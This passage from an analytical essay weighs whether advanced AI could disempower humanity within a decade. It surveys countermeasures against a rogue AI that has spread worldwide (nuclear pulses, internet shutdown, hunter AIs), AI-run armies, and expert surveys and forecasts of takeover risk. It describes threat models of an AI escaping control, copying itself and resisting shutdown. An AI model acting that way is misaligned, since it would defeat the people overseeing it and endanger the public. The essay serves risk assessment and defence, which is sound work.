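Chips made before licensing began would be a problem for some years. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would make up an eighth of the total after three years. But they would still have as much processing power as all AI chips had at the start, less whatever had worn out. An AI that controlled a small part of that could be dangerous, though its opponents would have much more. If governments began controlling chips only when AI matched the best scientists, most of the old chips would fail within the ten years, by AI Impacts' estimate of how long chips last, but people would be exposed in the early years, when the controls were least complete.

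### If the AI has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if these efforts failed. It assumes that an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the US could carry out quickly without other countries' agreement.

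| Measure | How it might help | Why it might fail | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | The electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids | Buildings shield the computers inside them | Widespread loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI can't easily spread or coordinate | Data can take other routes, and existing copies keep running | Severe disruption to banking, industry and emergency services |
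| Using other AI against it | It takes over the rogue AI's computers or deletes the rogue AI | The rogue AI may be more capable | Probably the least, unless people lose control of this AI too |

Using nuclear explosions to disable the AI's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse looks like the worst option. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. A metal-sided building without windows would reduce the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, and the only way to find out how well real data centres would withstand a pulse is to try it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and fire back. Even if they didn't, the pulses would destroy much of the equipment people needed to fight the AI.

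Nobody can switch off the internet from a single point. It has more than 1,000 exchanges, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. People could probably disrupt most of the traffic by closing the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and cutting important groups of cables, but private links and satellites would still carry some. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks easier to shut down, since only 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them are American. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, which would last about a day, and an AI could use the addresses directly. Once the internet was down, people would also have to find and delete the AI without using the internet themselves.

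Vermeer thinks that using other AI against a rogue AI would be relatively more likely to work. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI relied on stolen computers. But he worries that the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, in which case people might not be able to control it either.

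He concludes that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is very important because the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, similarly want governments and developers to encourage strong safety cultures and make systems secure by design.

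Vermeer's findings are discouraging, but they apply only to the late stage he studied. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when people know where the AI is running. People would usually know this for today's largest models. The defence may therefore depend most on how long the most capable systems will need large data centres. If AI that outdoes the best scientists can run on a desktop computer by the end of the ten years, cutting the power to a few hundred buildings won't stop it.

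People could also make the targets harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which expresses optimism that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. Such safeguards would have a big advantage over an off switch because they would also protect people from downloadable models and from criminals or governments who used AI to seize power. But a great deal of hardening remains to be done, and many maintainers are already struggling to fix the flaws that AI has found.

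### Armies that rely on AI

An AI would have less need to build its own army if people had already put AI in charge of theirs. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

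Governments are moving more slowly on international rules. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even if the experts finish on time, the American command will have been working for about a year before the text is ready.

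"Autonomous" can describe a drone that picks its own targets or one that flies itself to a place chosen by an officer, so a new military command is not evidence that AI decides whom to kill. A drone has room for only a small computer, so an AI able to plan a takeover would have to control it from elsewhere, through a link that people might cut. The greater danger would come from AI that planned operations and gave orders to thousands of drones at once.

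Human soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A plotter, human or AI, who controlled an automated army would not have to worry about soldiers refusing. People who wanted to resist would also have fewer trained soldiers on their side.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people, warns that AI may also shorten the time people have to respond and make failures harder to correct. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike will probably trust the machine's recommendation. To make human control of military AI effective, the report recommends independent review, records of what the system did and tests of how people work with it.

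Military AI could also help people to defend themselves. Automated defences might stop an attack that was too fast for human crews, and a hostile AI would have to overcome several countries' forces, which run on different systems and have good reason to distrust each other. The account of the Washington exercise raises the possibility that people who allowed their AI only to follow simple orders would lose to an AI without that restriction. If so, they might have to give their own systems more freedom to have any chance of winning, and then rely on those systems to give up that freedom afterwards.

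Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, as long as they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with and can change the arrangement. An army could meet these conditions by practising without AI, much as navies still teach sailors to navigate by the stars. But its commanders are unlikely to switch the AI off outside exercises while a rival's is still running.

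## What surveys and forecasts say

Hardly anyone has estimated how likely it is that AI could disempower humanity within ten years of matching the best scientists. Forecasters have answered related questions. Cotra and Lee, for example, estimated when AI could manage without people, and thousands of AI researchers have estimated the chance of a catastrophe. But we can infer little about whether someone thinks AI could take over from their estimate of whether it *will*.

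### Answers to Bensinger's chart

When Bensinger circulated his chart in December 2023, several people replied with their own answers, including Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Tang expected that AI would be able to disempower humanity within the ten years but would not do it. Tang thought that researchers would keep AI aligned and that governments would be generally reasonable.

Another respondent put the chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity between 1% and 50%, leaning towards the low end because of regulation and lack of time, and the chance that it actually would at less than 1%. The two respondents both expected humans to stay in charge but disagreed about how strong AI would be.

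Other respondents understood the question differently. One thought AI was unlikely to be able to disempower humanity because doing so would take more than scientific skill, such as persuasiveness and a drive for power. A drive for power is a motive, so this estimate is partly about what AI would want. Another respondent would consider humanity still in power if most governments kept collecting taxes and spending them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half of the world's energy served purposes that particular people had chosen. Under this definition, humanity could still be in power even if AI systems ran every army.

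These people had come across Bensinger's chart and wanted to publish their views, so they are not a representative sample of any wider group. Some may have looked at his own answers first, which he warned could influence theirs. They also replied three years ago, before most of the evidence about AI's hacking and research skills existed.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a much larger survey from autumn 2023. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI journals and conferences the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. They asked each participant one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

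| What might cause it | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause such an outcome. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey. Mentioning a specific danger apparently makes people think it more likely. The effect can be much larger among people with less training. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

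Two other questions in the survey more directly concern AI's abilities. Researchers supposed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years and thirty years later. The median estimates were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues did not ask about ten years, but a straight line between those figures gives about 24%.

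That gives a rough idea of how many researchers would accept the ten-year claim if it required superintelligence, but it starts much later than the claim does, from machines that could do every task. Those would already include robots able to run chip factories and fight wars. On Karnofsky's view, they might not need to become any smarter to disempower humanity.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, when it answered critics in its *FAQ*. Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject.

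In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking AI researchers for such probabilities. They think it treats AI researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain those researchers are. In summer 2024 they asked 4,260 researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

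The two surveys can be reconciled, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Neither result shows how powerful researchers expect AI to become.

### What a 5% estimate leaves out

Since "able" means that an attempt would succeed, the chance of an AI takeover is

chance that AI becomes able × chance that it tries, if it is able

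Four people could therefore agree that a takeover has a 5% chance while disagreeing completely about the ten-year claim:

| Chance that AI becomes able | Chance that it tries, if able | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The person in the top row is confident that AI will be strong enough to win and that it will nearly always leave people in charge. The person in the bottom row thinks any AI that strong would attack, but doubts that one will ever exist. Better alignment would reassure the first person much more than better defences would, if they think the defences will probably fail anyway.

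High estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are more informative than low ones about whether AI could cause one. Soares's 77% implies at least a 77% chance that AI would be able to cause a catastrophe, whereas a 5% estimate implies only that this chance is at least 5%. Carlsmith's 5% was the product of six probabilities, including 40% for the step closest to the ten-year claim, to which Soares gave 95%. Anyone who saw only Carlsmith's final figure might have thought he considered AI far weaker than he did.

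Survey answers are even harder to interpret because they include other routes to disaster. If a respondent's 5% estimate mostly reflects the risk of terrorists using AI to design a disease, it is almost no evidence of AI's ability to take over. The estimate also depends on how likely people are to build such advanced AI, which the ten-year claim assumes they will.

### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree

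In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views about AI and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Eleven were experts worried about AI, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses "superforecasters" for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament, or who did very well in a later public one.

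The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but barely changed their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

In this study, a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Humanity losing all its power to AI would not count if the population stayed large and prosperous. So a sceptic could put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and still think AI would probably be able to take control.

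The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, whether it would often develop goals that led to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. These disagreements affect both columns of the table above. The institute also asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future and dominate them as they now dominate other animals. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This question probably came closest of any in these studies to measuring views on AI's power, though a reader pointed out that it might include a world in which people willingly followed faithful AI advisers.

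Much of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Someone who expects slow change could therefore reject the ten-year claim and still expect AI to be able to take over eventually.

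The participants also looked for questions, answerable before 2030, that might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that some of this disagreement comes from using a single number to express both evidence and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. Someone could know that between one and four of the six sides have a star, and still estimate a one-in-three chance of rolling a star based on the visible sides.

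Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could agree about the strength of the evidence *for* catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Suppose both put that evidence at 0.05%. If the sceptics put the evidence against at 49.95% and treat the rest as unknown, their probability is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 49.95), or 0.1%. If the concerned group puts the evidence against at only 0.15%, its probability is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Nobody asked the participants for these figures, and Lohn admits that people would be guessing at them too. But separating evidence from what is unknown is useful for the ten-year claim, because nobody has seen a powerful AI attempt a takeover, and a person who says 50% may mean only that they have no idea.

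### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May answers about AGI. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

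The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The ten years in the claim could start earlier or later than these dates. AI could outdo the best scientists before it could replace a 90th-percentile lawyer or manager, or it could match most professionals while the best scientists stayed ahead.

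The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching the top level, which Silver illustrates with the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. AI that important might well be able to disempower people, but it could also remain under human control.

A month later, the panel considered a scenario in which AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimates of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years were:

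| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |

The rapid scenario is useful because it assumes AI strong enough to start the ten-year period, which would then run to about 2040. But the forecast covers mass death from any AI-related cause, including misuse, and excludes a takeover that killed few people. The 5% could therefore be consistent with any of the views in the earlier table.

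Some panellists thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed so many people. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. This fits titotal's hope that an early failure would warn people, though they might learn little about a hostile AI from an accident at a power station.

### How well people have predicted AI so far

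Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. According to Axios, he told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". He seems to be right, since nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers. But people have also forecast AI's skills and their effects, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

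Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the predictions of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as extinction.

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on open-ended machine learning problems (expert level is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
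| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs completed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competition tasks solved | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans calling technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Despite being so worried about AI, these forecasters underestimated its hacking skills and its revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. But the short-term forecasts of those who expected AI to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, so short-term accuracy is little help in choosing between the long-term forecasts.

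The 2026 panel was too cautious as well. Its experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If task length had grown at the pace METR reported in November, AI would have reached eight hours around October 2026.

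Forecasters were almost exactly right about the mathematics test in the table, but much too cautious about famous unsolved problems. In 2023, the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The proof produced with AI in November 2026 settled the Riemann hypothesis three years later. Even the institute's panel, asked much more recently, gave only a 20% chance that AI would solve or significantly help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, as Bazir reported. If the panel has been too cautious about AGI in the same way, the ten years could begin long before 2050.
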